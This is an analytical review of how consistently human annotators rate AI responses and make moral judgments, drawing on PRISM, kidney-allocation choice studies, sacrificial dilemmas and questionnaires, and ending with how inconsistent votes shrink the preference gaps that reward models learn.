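The figures 44 and 65 can't be converted into rates because the researchers don't report how many identical responses participants scored within 15 points of each other. They acknowledge that they analyzed only inconsistent cases and so cannot estimate how common each kind of instability is.

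The reported counts barely narrow down how often people's ratings were inconsistent. Of the 683 pairs, 547 had scores less than 15 points apart. If all 547 involved identical responses from the same model, 44 of 591 such pairs would be inconsistent, or about 7%, but if none did, all 44 such pairs would be inconsistent, or 100%.

The 44 cases may also represent fewer than 44 separate judgments. Someone who scores one reply three times creates three pairs of scores. The scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the reply to "Hello" differ by 40, 50 and 90 points, so this participant could account for three of the 44 cases.

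### Why the appendix reports 55%

An appendix to the same paper gives much higher counts. At the same similarity threshold of 0.90, it lists 43,933 pairs of scores from PRISM, of which 24,138, or 54.9%, differ by at least 15 points. That is 64 times as many pairs as in the main analysis, and almost three times the rate of inconsistency. For identical prompts, the appendix lists 14,576 inconsistent pairs, compared with 135 in the main analysis. Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain the difference.

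The larger pool may include pairs of rival answers to the same message. Four answers to one opening message make six pairs, all of which would pass any similarity threshold because they share a prompt. The 8,011 opening messages could form up to 48,066 such pairs, but some models failed to answer, which reduces the number. If every later message received two scored answers, the totals that Kirk and colleagues report leave 30,049 scored answers to opening messages. These would form between about 42,100 and 44,100 pairs, depending on how the missing answers were distributed. The appendix's figure of 43,933 falls within that range.

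Reaching 43,933 pairs would also be hard without rival answers. Participants wrote about 18 messages each on average, but the pool contains about 29 pairs per person, so many participants would have had to send nearly the same message repeatedly.

This is strong circumstantial evidence, but it doesn't prove what the pool contains. Rival answers share one prompt, so they should all have remained when the researchers required a similarity of exactly 1.00, but the pool fell to 26,582 pairs. Rounding in the software could put some identical prompts slightly below 1, but the paper doesn't say whether it did.

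If the pool consists mainly of competing answers, the 55% rate does not indicate unreliable ratings. PRISM asked participants to score competing answers so that researchers could see which ones participants preferred. A difference of at least 15 points would usually mean that a participant liked one answer more than another.

The larger pool also seems to have affected the main results. Ghafouri and colleagues report 683 pairs and an average score difference of 23.7 points across all candidate pairs. But 547 of the 683 pairs differed by less than 15 points, so the other 136 would have to differ by at least 59 points on average for the overall average to reach 23.7. The 44 identical cases differed by only 35 on average. The 23.7 average therefore probably describes a different set of pairs.

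The same may be true of their claim that the median participant gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of similar pairs. That figure is close to the 54.9% for the larger pool and far from the 19.9% for the smaller one. From this figure, the researchers conclude that the typical annotator is routinely inconsistent. But if it comes from rival answers, it may show only that a typical participant saw clear differences between models.

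### Whether participants scored the repeats at different times

Ghafouri and colleagues say that participants scored the identical responses on different occasions, but they do not report the times. Because the task averaged 70 minutes, most scores from one person were probably minutes apart. Many of the identical responses may have appeared together on the same screen, and the requirement that both responses come from the same model would not exclude any of these pairs.

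Some published examples look like replies to later messages in a conversation. One participant wrote "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", and the reply mentioned investment tips the model had already given. The participant scored two copies of this reply 100 and 50. The model may well have produced both copies at once; otherwise, the participant must have sent the same thanks twice and got the same reply. The message about insurrection began with "I disagree", so it was probably a later message too. The scores of 63 and 85 may therefore have come from a single screen rather than two occasions.

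In the "Hello" example, however, at least one of the score changes occurred between messages that were possibly only a few minutes apart. PRISM showed at most two answers from one model at a time, so three scores for the same model's reply must have come from at least two messages.

If a participant could see both copies of a reply, carelessness with the slider would explain different scores more simply than a change of preference. Four of the paper's nine examples from PRISM include a score of exactly 50, which is surprisingly common for a slider with 100 positions and no visible numbers. If the slider started in the middle, some of these scores may come from participants who never moved it.

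PRISM is public and links every score to a participant and a conversation, so researchers could resolve much of this uncertainty. They could count all pairs of identical responses, including those with similar scores, and separate the pairs that appeared together from those that belonged to different messages.

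## How stable moral and political judgments are when people are asked again

Researchers have retested moral judgments more thoroughly than ratings of AI responses. Some did this because they want AI systems to learn moral preferences from people's choices, such as which patient should get a scarce organ. A choice between two patients has the same form as a choice between two AI responses, and researchers fit the Bradley-Terry model to both.

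### Choosing who gets a kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online to decide which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the first study, participants saw how many decades of life each patient would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they drank before diagnosis and how many serious crimes they had committed. The second study used years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity.

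Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and participants could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six pairs came up in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and which patient was on the left to make repeated pairs harder to recognize. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but many dropped out. The results cover only the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who gave at least half of the requested responses.

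Boerstler and colleagues measured response stability, the share of presentations on which a person gave their most frequent answer. This share can't fall below 50%, and a person who answered all 20 presentations in the second study by coin toss would average about 59%.

| Pair in the second study | Share of all choices that went to the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
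| Uncontroversial 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Uncontroversial 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Uncontroversial 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

The high stability on uncontroversial pairs was almost inevitable, because if 99% of all choices favor one patient, hardly anyone can have switched between the two. The controversial pairs are more informative because people could have disagreed with each other while staying consistent themselves. In the second controversial pair, stability would have been 100% if 53% of participants had chosen one patient every time and 47% the other, but it was 86%.

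In the first study, only one of the three pairs the researchers expected to be controversial really divided people, and its stability was 90%. On the other two, 92% of choices went to the same patient, and stability was 94% and 95%.

Individual participants varied widely around the averages. On each controversial pair in the second study, 15 to 23 of the roughly 50 participants never changed their answer. Another eight or nine chose their more frequent option less than 70% of the time, as most people answering at random would. But 13 to 19 were between 70% and 89% stable, which is steadier than most people answering at random but too erratic for a fixed opinion with an occasional slip, so they fit neither group in Converse's model. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

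Response stability also looks higher than the match rates in most other retests. Someone who chooses the same patient eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%, but only 29 of the 45 possible pairs of their answers match, or 64%. Based on the averages and spread that Boerstler and colleagues report, two answers about the same controversial pair of patients would match roughly 80% of the time. That is close to the 77% in Jenke and King's surveys, which mostly concerned hypothetical political candidates.

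### Why some choices were less stable

Careless clicking was probably not the main cause of the instability. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice and could go back, but they went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs. Haste doesn't explain the instability either. On the controversial pairs, participants took an average of 11 to 14 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9 to 10 seconds when they kept to it. Jenke and King showed that forcing people to rush makes them less consistent, but participants in the kidney study could take their time and seem to have spent longer on choices they found difficult.

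The number of differences between the patients mattered little. The patients differed on all five features in the first uncontroversial pair and in all three controversial pairs.

How strongly a participant favored one patient over the other predicted stability better. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feature, then added up the weighted features to get a priority score for each patient. On the controversial pairs, participants' choices were more stable when the gap between the two scores was larger (a correlation of 0.54).

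For example, a hypothetical participant scores patients by adding 0.3 points for each year of life gained, 0.8 for each elderly dependent and 1 for each year on the waiting list, and ignores everything else.

| | Controversial 1 | Uncontroversial 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A: years gained, dependents, years waiting | 25, 2, 5 | 20, 1, 5 |
| Patient B: years gained, dependents, years waiting | 20, 1, 7 | 10, 0, 5 |
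| Score for A | 14.1 | 11.8 |
| Score for B | 13.8 | 8.0 |
| Chance of choosing A | 57% | 98% |
| Chance that two answers match | 51% | 96% |

The chances of choosing A come from the Bradley-Terry formula. The participant applies the same rule to both pairs every time, yet their choices are almost random on one pair and almost perfectly consistent on the other.

The correlation may exaggerate the effect of closeness because the researchers estimated the weights from all of a participant's choices, including those on the repeated pairs. Switching back and forth on a pair would therefore pull its two estimated scores closer together.

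A larger study avoided this problem. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used similar choices with eight features per patient and up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Of 1,410 participants, they analyzed the 404 who gave valid responses in at least three sessions. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and their trade-offs ranged from the simplest, where one feature favored one patient and seven favored the other, to the hardest, where four features favored each.

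On average, participants departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so least on the simplest pairs. At the 20% average, two answers from the same participant to the same pair would match roughly 60% to 80% of the time, closer to 60% if everyone wavered equally and closer to 80% if a minority did most of the wavering.

Keswani and colleagues estimated each person's weights only from pairs that were not repeated, and still found that people were less stable when the two patients' scores were close. But their method has a different weakness. The formula gives smaller weights to people who choose erratically, which makes the two patients' scores look close in every pair those people judge. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling each person's weights to the same overall size. Since each study avoids the other's main weakness, the link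 between close scores and instability is fairly convincing. Neither study proves that closeness is the cause, because the pairs also differed in other ways.

### Whether people change the rule they use

People may also become inconsistent because they start to weigh the features differently. To look for this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's 60 choices in each session. They then used the models from two sessions to predict the participant's choices on the same 10,000 random pairs of patients. Their measure, model stability, is the share of pairs on which the two models agree, corrected for chance as in Cohen's kappa. If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance agreement is 50%, model stability is 0.70. It tended to be lower for sessions further apart, as it would be if people gradually changed their rules, but the correlation with time was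 only −0.12.

Boerstler and colleagues had used a similar measure without the correction for chance. Models fitted to the same person's answers in different sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs. Models of a simulated decision-maker who followed a fixed rule agreed on more than 88%. The researchers take the difference as evidence that people changed their rules between sessions. However, a real person would waver on close calls, unlike the simulated decision-maker, and this would make the fitted models differ even if the person's rule stayed the same.

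The same study found that models of different people agreed on about 74% of pairs, only about 6 percentage points less than models of the same person. This gap probably understates how much more consistent people are with themselves than with each other. The researchers compared different people using models fitted to all of each person's sessions, but compared each person with themselves using models fitted to single sessions, and models fitted to less data contain more error.

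Keswani and colleagues looked more closely at how people's rules changed. They divided participants at the median on response stability and again at the median on model stability, which produced four groups:

| | Models more stable | Models less stable |
|---|---|---|
| Answers more stable | 147 people | 49 people |
| Answers less stable | 55 people | 153 people |

A median split labels about half of the participants "less stable" no matter how consistent everyone is, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is.

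The researchers also measured how many features each person's choices depended on, using entropy, which is 0 if one feature decides everything and about 2.08 if all eight count equally. Entropy fell in both groups with more stable answers (its correlations with session number were −0.23 and −0.19). These people seem to have simplified their rule by relying more on the feature they considered most important. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or been tired and looking for a shortcut. Someone who did this might change their answer to a difficult pair once and then stick to the new answer.

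The 153 people whose answers and models were less stable showed no such trend. They kept using many features, and the estimated importance of each feature varied from session to session. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have treated each pair as a separate problem or chosen somewhat randomly.

The evidence that this group changed its rules is weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the total change in feature importance, but this total accumulates from the first session, so it can only increase. Sixty choices are also few for estimating the importance of eight features, and random variation in those choices would change the estimates even if the rules stayed the same. Models trained on this group's choices predicted its later choices less accurately, but this would happen whether people changed their rules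 or chose erratically.

### Sacrificing one person to save five

If people change their minds for good reasons, their new answers should last. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) tested this by asking participants about the same six dilemmas three times, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma, someone could cause one person's death to save others, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railroad car. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", with "Neither" in the middle.

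Among the 288 people in the first two rounds, an average of 49% changed their rating of a given dilemma. Many of these changes were small, but an average of 14% of people switched from one side of the scale to the other, and another 11% moved to or from the midpoint. The share who switched sides ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. Those who switched moved by an average of 3.6 points, so most did more than shift their answer slightly across the middle.

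A few careless participants can't account for these reversals. About 46% of people reversed no judgments, 33% reversed one, 16% reversed two and 5% reversed more. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing their judgment on each dilemma, the expected figures would be 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%.

The average correlation between first and second ratings was 0.66, the same as in an earlier study of such dilemmas by Erik Helzer and colleagues. However, correlations are a poor guide to which dilemmas produced stable answers. The dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a patient to provide organs for five others had the fewest changed ratings, but its correlation was below average, at 0.61. This is probably because most people gave it similar ratings, and correlations tend to be lower when ratings vary little.

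In the third round, the 241 remaining participants often changed their answers again. The odds of reversing a judgment were about five times as high for people who had already reversed it between the first two rounds. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. Scores on a test of open-minded thinking didn't predict who would switch sides. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that reasoned changes of mind explain little of the instability. One would expect repeated reversals from people who find the two sides evenly balanced, although the study didn't measure how close each choice felt.

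### Moral questionnaires

Dilemmas are difficult by design, so people might give steadier answers to ordinary moral questions. Rehren (2020) expected this in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a master's project that used the same dilemma data. Rehren compared the dilemmas with statements from two questionnaires. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how strongly people endorse five kinds of moral concern: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire covers seven, including family, property and returning favors.

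Some of the figures came from studies by Jesse Graham and Oliver Curry and their colleagues. Rehren calculated others from the data in *Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019), for which Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to the same 127 people three times over about three and a half years.

| Measure | People | Time between answers | What the researchers correlated | Retest correlation |
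|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 241 | 6 to 8 days | Single ratings | 0.67 on average |
| Moral Foundations (Graham) | 123 | 37 days | Averages of several statements | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| Moral Foundations (Curry) | 137 | 30 days | Averages of several statements | 0.46 to 0.75 |
| Moral Foundations (Hatemi) | 127 | 2.5 years | Single statements | 0.68 to 0.73 |
| Moral Foundations (Hatemi) | 127 | 1 year | Single statements | 0.73 to 0.83 |
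| Morality-as-Cooperation (Curry) | 137 | 30 days | Averages of several statements | 0.66 to 0.87 |

Rehren concluded that judgments about dilemmas were roughly as stable as other moral judgments. But some of the comparisons favor the questionnaires, because averaging several statements reduces random error. If an average of three statements has a retest correlation of 0.70, the Spearman-Brown formula implies only about 0.44 for each statement alone. Judgments about dilemmas were stable compared with that. The single statements in the data from Hatemi and colleagues were also much more stable than this, even over years. It's unclear why, but people who stay in a study for that long may be unusually consistent.

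Other moral questionnaires give similar results. *Moral expansiveness short form* tested a scale of how widely people extend moral concern, such as to animals or strangers, and found a correlation of 0.61 between 307 people's scores five weeks apart. *Moralized Rationality* measured how far people see relying on logic and evidence as a moral matter, and found a correlation of 0.75 for people retested after two months and 0.79 for those retested after four.

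The time between answers seems to matter little. In the data from Hatemi and colleagues, 10% to 15% of people switched sides on a typical statement over one year, and 13% to 20% did over two and a half years. These rates are close to the 14% who switched sides on the dilemmas within about a week. If people's moral views were steadily changing, many more should have switched over the longer periods. Most of the inconsistency therefore probably comes from people answering differently from one occasion to the next, as it did in Converse's political data.

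Researchers disagree about whether such results count as stable. An abstract reproduced on psychologist Jonathan Haidt's website, The Righteous Mind, reports "substantial variability in individual-level moral foundations across time". Haidt, who helped develop the theory behind the questionnaire, objected that the measure used in the first round was too poor to support this conclusion.

### Political attitudes

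Some political attitudes are much more stable than others, even within one survey. In the interviews that Converse analyzed, party loyalty was far more stable than opinions on policy. Answers about electric power and housing, a relatively technical subject, were less stable than answers on a typical issue. Party loyalty may be more stable partly because it is an identity that people keep between elections, whereas they may have to form an opinion about power companies when an interviewer asks.

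Moral statements were also more stable than these policy opinions. In the data from Hatemi and colleagues, single statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire had average correlations of about 0.7 over two and a half years, well above the 0.3 to 0.5 typical of Converse's policy questions over two years. One statement is that hurting a defenseless animal is one of the worst things a person could do. Most people have probably thought about cruelty to animals before, and they need no knowledge of policy to answer. The two groups answered about half a century apart and used different scales, so the size of the gap means little. But if moral content made answers unstable, one would expect the moral statements to have had lower correlations than the policy questions.

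Comparisons within a single survey give better evidence that familiarity matters. For example, ratings of Edward Kennedy were more stable than ratings of the less well-known Henry Jackson. Freeder and colleagues found that people with more political knowledge had more stable opinions, which also suggests that familiarity matters, though it doesn't show which causes the other.

Hatemi and colleagues concluded that people's political beliefs predict their moral foundations, whereas the usual theory holds that moral foundations shape political beliefs. A person's answers to moral questions may therefore depend partly on their political loyalties.

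### Moral subject matter, close calls and familiarity

The kidney studies show that moral subject matter alone does not make people inconsistent. Every pair of patients involved the same life-and-death decision, and the same people judged all the pairs. Their judgments were about 99% stable when one patient had a clear advantage and 86% to 88% stable when the advantages conflicted.

*Moralized Rationality* offers a more direct comparison because it used one scale to measure how far people see rationality as a moral matter and another to measure how important it is to them personally. The retest correlations were 0.77 for the moral scale and 0.79 for the personal one, so moral framing made almost no difference to stability.

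An issue can divide the public even if most individuals find it easy to decide. Someone with a firm view on abortion may give the same answer every time, even if half the country disagrees. In the kidney study, many participants always gave the same answer on the pairs that divided the group most. Others changed their answers, presumably because they saw strong reasons on both sides. How often people change their answers on a contested issue therefore depends on how many of them are torn, which the overall split of opinion doesn't show.

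Familiarity can also grow during a study. Among the same 241 people in the dilemma study, the average correlation rose from 0.67 between the first and second rounds to 0.74 between the second and third. They may have become surer of their views or remembered their earlier answers. Participants in the kidney studies were laypeople making hypothetical choices, and Boerstler and colleagues note that doctors or kidney patients might be more or less consistent.

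## Whether value-laden content is rated less consistently than generic content

There appears to be no study in which the same annotators twice rated AI responses to both generic and value-laden prompts under the same conditions. The existing evidence is indirect and doesn't show that people rate either kind of content less consistently.

The comparison also involves three separate questions: how often ratings change, how far they move, and why. Suppose an annotator rescores ten greetings and ten political answers. The scores of five greetings change by 4 points each, and the score of one political answer changes by 60. The greetings' scores changed more often, but the political answers' scores moved further on average (6 points against 2). If changes of up to 15 points count as consistent, the greetings were rated with 100% consistency and the political answers with 90%. These figures don't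 show whether the annotator changed their mind about the political answer or misclicked.

### The 44 conflicting PRISM scores by content type

Ghafouri and colleagues report what kind of content lay behind the 44 PRISM cases in which a participant gave conflicting scores to identical responses:

| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Uncrystallized preference |
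|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Task-based | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

Generic content accounts for 41% of the cases and value-laden content for 9%, but these shares don't measure how consistently people score each type. Calculating the rates of conflict also requires knowing how many repeated responses of each type received similar scores. If participants had scored 180 repeated generic responses and 8 repeated value-laden ones, the rates would be 10% and 50%. If the totals were 36 and 80, the rates would be 50% and 5%.

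PRISM probably contains many more exact repeats of greetings. Kirk and colleagues note that most near-identical opening messages from the same participant were greetings. Across all participants, the three largest groups of matching openers were "Hello" (60 messages), "Hello, how are you" (34) and "Hi" (21). The next largest groups, about whether God exists and about abortion, had 14 messages each. Replies to greetings are also the most likely to match word for word. Greetings would therefore make up most of the 44 cases even if people rated all content equally consistently.

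The mix of conversations in PRISM doesn't solve this problem. After filtering the dataset for language and personal information, *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) counted 2,876 unguided conversations, 2,308 guided toward participants' values and 2,279 guided toward controversy. The two guided types made up 61% of the total, yet only four of the 44 cases were value-laden. A conversation about immigration can end with "thank you", which counts as generic, so the small number of value-laden cases isn't evidence that people score value-laden content very consistently. Kirk and colleagues caution that the conversation types don't perfectly match how subjective the content is.

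The cases also provide little evidence about how far ratings move. The average difference was 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences. If three of the non-attitudes came from the participant who scored the reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100, the average difference for the other 22 was about 33.3 points, so one person could account for nearly all of the gap.

The table also doesn't show why ratings changed, because the coder used the content to help choose the label. Even if every label is correct, finding no non-attitudes among only four value-laden cases is compatible with a true share as high as 60%. All four artifacts came from subjective content, but in both published examples the AI had repeated the user's message, which could happen with any subject.

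In PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, the same researchers did find what they considered non-attitudes on morally serious content. They counted 31 of 392 observations, in which annotators rated the less harmful of two requests as over 15 points more harmful than the other. The rate was 3% for requests about grooming children, 7% for students' records, 10% for cruelty to animals and 11% for self-injury. The absence of non-attitudes from PRISM's value-laden cases may therefore be due more to the coding method than to the content.

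### Indifference between acceptable greetings

An annotator who gives a greeting 100 and later 50 may still have a clear opinion that any polite reply is acceptable. Such an annotator would call the greeting acceptable every time and, if asked to choose between two polite greetings, would keep saying "about the same". Their scores vary only because PRISM gave them no guidance on where an acceptable greeting belongs between "Terrible" and "Perfect".

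Scores from different people fit this explanation. Kirk and colleagues found eight participants who had typed "hello" and received the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" Their average scores for it ranged from 21 to 100. Differences in how people use the scale could easily produce this spread, while contested values are unlikely to explain it.

The interface may also have contributed. Kirk and colleagues report an unusual number of scores at 1 and 100, the two ends of the slider, and at exactly 50, which they attribute to participants not moving it. A participant with no reason to distinguish one greeting from another might leave the slider at 50 one time and push it to 100 the next.

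Indifference doesn't explain every case. Someone who finds a greeting acceptable has no obvious reason to rate it near "Terrible", so a score of 10 looks more like carelessness, confusion about the scale or a passing dislike of canned replies.

### Identical replies scored side by side

PRISM participants sometimes received two or three identical replies to the same message, usually from closely related models. Kirk and colleagues found 44 sets of identical replies, each scored by one person. The count of conflicting scores is also 44, but this is a coincidence. The sets include similar scores as well as different ones, and most involve more than one model, which Ghafouri and colleagues excluded.

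Participants gave these replies nearly the same score, with a median difference of 1 point and an average of 5.8. Three-quarters of the sets differed by no more than about 6 points, so at most a quarter could have reached the 15-point threshold. When different people scored identical replies to the same message, their scores differed by 35.4 points on average.

The published examples include both generic and value-laden content:

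| User's message | AI's reply | One participant's scores |
|---|---|---|
| "hello" | Offered to help | 97, 93 and 97 |
| Whether Donald Trump should go to jail | Declined to give an opinion | 33 and 32 |
| Whether a trans woman should compete against other women in professional sports | Said there were reasonable arguments on several sides | 5 and 6 |

These participants scored replies on divisive subjects at least as consistently as they scored the greeting. But the researchers chose the examples to illustrate the analysis and did not report average differences for each content type. The participants could also see the identical replies together, so they may have set the sliders to match. The result measures how precisely people can place a slider, and doesn't show whether they would give the same score a week later.

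### Why agreement between people doesn't answer the question

Most comparisons across content types measure agreement between different people, which can change independently of how consistent each person is. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, annotators scored some texts twice. In the first round, the correlation between any two annotators' scores for these texts was between -0.24 and 0.24. In the second round, two annotators agreed more with each other than with their own earlier scores.

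People also disagree a good deal about uncontroversial content. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had new annotators score responses from 100 of PRISM's unguided conversations, after removing anything offensive or distressing. Among the 48 people who read the responses as text, the intraclass correlation for a single annotator was 0.24, so only about a quarter of the variation in scores came from differences between the responses. The rest came from differences between people and from random error, which the researchers couldn't separate because nobody scored the same response twice. Averaging about nine people's scores raised reliability to 0.74. The study left out PRISM's values-guided and controversy-guided conversations, so it can't show whether people disagree more about those.

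Agreement between raters can depend as much on the criterion as on the subject. In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026), people rated replies to hateful and misleading posts on several qualities. All the replies concerned contentious subjects, but in one of the surveys people agreed most on how well a reply corrected the facts, with a kappa of 0.35.

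People also agree less when they judge on behalf of someone else. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) compared ordinary prompts with versions tailored to a particular user's needs. Agreement between human judges fell from 94% to 40%, although the sample was so small that the second figure had a margin of error of 43 percentage points. The judges may not have shared the user's preferences, and they had longer responses to read and more requirements to check.

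People can disagree more about style than about values. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied Community Alignment, a dataset in which people compared AI responses to prompts about their values. They estimated how much each response feature's effect on people's choices varied between annotators. The most divisive feature was the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators. The next most divisive, at 0.22, was also about format. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Each person might still apply their own preference very consistently.

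Disagreement about political content may also come from unclear instructions. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three doctoral students classify texts from 14 political science studies. Language models and crowdworkers disagreed most about the texts that the students also disagreed about, and clarifying a vague set of coding rules increased agreement. Classifying a text differs from stating a preference, but the result suggests that some apparent disagreement about values could come from a vague criterion.

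### Putting retests on the same scale

Studies that retest the same person are more relevant, but they report their results in different ways. The kidney studies reported response stability, which averaged about 87% on the pairs of patients that divided people. For a person with a response stability of s, the expected match rate between two answers is:

match rate = s² + (1 − s)²

If everyone is equally stable, with s at 0.87, the match rate is 0.757 + 0.017, or about 77%. If half the participants were perfectly stable and half were 74% stable, the average would still be 87%, but the match rate would be the average of 100% and 62%, or 81%. Participants did vary, so the true figure is probably nearer 80%.

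The table applies the same approach to other retests. It also shows how often answers would match by chance if people chose each option equally often, along with a chance-corrected score similar to Cohen's kappa.

| What people judged | Time between answers | Answers that matched | Matches expected by chance | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney (divisive pairs) | Up to two weeks | 77% to 80% | 50% | 0.54 to 0.60 |
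| Whether to sacrifice one person to save others | About a week | 75% | 39% | 0.59 |
| Whether a text is offensive | Two weeks | 74% | 50% | 0.49 |
| Which AI answer to their own question they preferred | Three days | 68% | 40% | 0.47 |
| Which side they took on a policy issue in the 1950s | Two years | 65% | 50% | 0.30 |

The 68% for everyday AI queries falls between the results for moral dilemmas and policy issues, so the results for value-laden content are not consistently higher or lower than those for generic content in these studies.

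The gap between 68% and 77% is also uncertain because some of the 24 mismatches in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the study of everyday queries, may have been ties. If nine were, participants' choices matched in 51 of the 66 comparisons where they picked a side both times, or 77%.

The studies differ in other ways that affect consistency. In the second kidney study, participants saw each repeated pair up to 20 times and may have remembered their earlier choices, whereas the participants with everyday queries saw each pair twice. The kidney study described each patient with five facts, while AI responses can differ in many more ways. The political interviews were two years apart, which left more time for real changes of mind.

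How close the options are may matter more than any of this. In choices between kidney patients, the match rate was about 98% when one patient had a clear advantage and about 77% on the divisive pairs. For AI answers, it was 74% when the participant had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Both differences are larger than the 9-point gap between the two studies, so that gap could come entirely from one study including more close calls than the other.

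Comparisons within a single study avoid some of these problems. Jenke and King's respondents answered questions about their gender far more consistently than questions about environmental regulation. But people know their own gender, whereas an annotator may have to guess whether an AI's factual answer is right. In *Consistency is Key*, labels for offensiveness were about as stable as those for grammar and meaning. Neither study asked people to rate AI responses.

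### An experiment that would separate content from closeness

To answer the question, researchers would need to vary the type of content and the closeness of the responses independently. The same annotators would judge pairs of all four kinds:

| | Clear preference | Close call |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | A friendly reply to "Hello" and one that is off topic | Two friendly replies to "Hello" |
| Value-laden | Answers for and against the death penalty, judged by someone with a firm view | The same two answers, judged by someone who is torn |

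A comparison is value-laden only if the responses express different values, so a controversial prompt is not enough. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses on subjects such as abortion and religion differed mainly in whether they gave substantive information or declined to answer. An annotator comparing two such responses may be judging how helpful they are rather than what they say about abortion.

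Several people should classify the prompts by content type before anyone rates the responses. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), two annotators agreed almost perfectly on a prompt's topic (kappa = 0.96) but less well on what the user wanted (kappa = 0.63), because they did not consistently treat value-laden questions as requests for an opinion. Researchers could analyze prompts with disputed labels separately.

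Researchers need to measure how close the choice is for each annotator, because a pair of responses that divides the public may be an easy choice for most individuals. In a first session, annotators would state how strongly they preferred one response in each pair. The researchers would use those answers only to sort the pairs into clear preferences and close calls. They would then measure consistency by comparing a second and third session, held a week apart. If they also used the first session to measure consistency, a careless choice would count both as a weak preference and as one of the changes that weak preferences are supposed to explain.

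The instructions, the options and the time between sessions should be the same for all pairs, and the responses should be of similar length. Half of the repeats should swap the responses' positions. The options should include a tie, and annotators should say how much each choice matters to them. Someone indifferent between two greetings would probably choose the tie repeatedly and say the choice matters little, whereas someone torn over the death penalty might switch sides and say the choice matters a lot.

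Researchers would need about 380 independent repeated comparisons of each kind of content to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 68% and 77%. The study of everyday queries had 75. The number needed in practice would be higher because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. A hundred people each judging ten pairs of each kind would provide 1,000 comparisons per kind, preferably spread over many prompts so that a few unusual ones couldn't skew the result.

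If consistency depends only on how close the two responses are, annotators might repeat, for example, 95% of their clear preferences and 70% of their close calls, whatever the content. If value-laden content also reduces consistency, annotators would repeat fewer of their choices on value-laden pairs than on equally close generic pairs. This effect might appear only in close calls, where annotators can most easily switch between competing considerations.

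Even if content made no difference by itself, ratings of generic content could be less consistent in practice. Suppose annotators repeated 95% of their choices on clear pairs and 70% on close calls, and that 80% of the generic pairs in a developer's dataset were close calls, compared with 40% of the value-laden pairs. Annotators would then repeat 75% of their generic choices and 85% of their value-laden ones. If the proportions of close calls were reversed, the result would be too, so researchers would also have to measure how common close calls are in the feedback that developers collect.

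## What inconsistent ratings do to averages and reward models

Developers usually combine many ratings into an average, a majority label or a reward model. This can cancel out errors that are as likely to go one way as the other, but not errors that most annotators make in the same direction.

### Random flips shrink a preference

Suppose 90% of annotators truly prefer response A to response B, but every annotator gives the opposite answer 20% of the time. A then gets 80% of the votes from people who prefer it and 20% of the votes from everyone else:

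0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If 90% of raters truly prefer a response but flipped votes reduce the observed share to 74%, a reward model fitted to those votes would learn less than half of the true reward gap. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 90% preference corresponds to a gap of 2.20, and a 74% preference to a gap of 1.05. More generally, if the true share is p and the flip rate is f, the observed share is f + (1 − 2f)p.

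| Share who truly prefer A | Share of votes for A with 20% flips | True reward gap | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

A stays ahead in every row and the gaps stay in the same order, as they would at any flip rate below 50%. The gaps shrink most for strong preferences, because A cannot get more than 80% of the votes and the learned gap cannot exceed 1.39.

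A flip rate of 20% would be enough to produce the 68% match rate in the three-day retest of AI responses.

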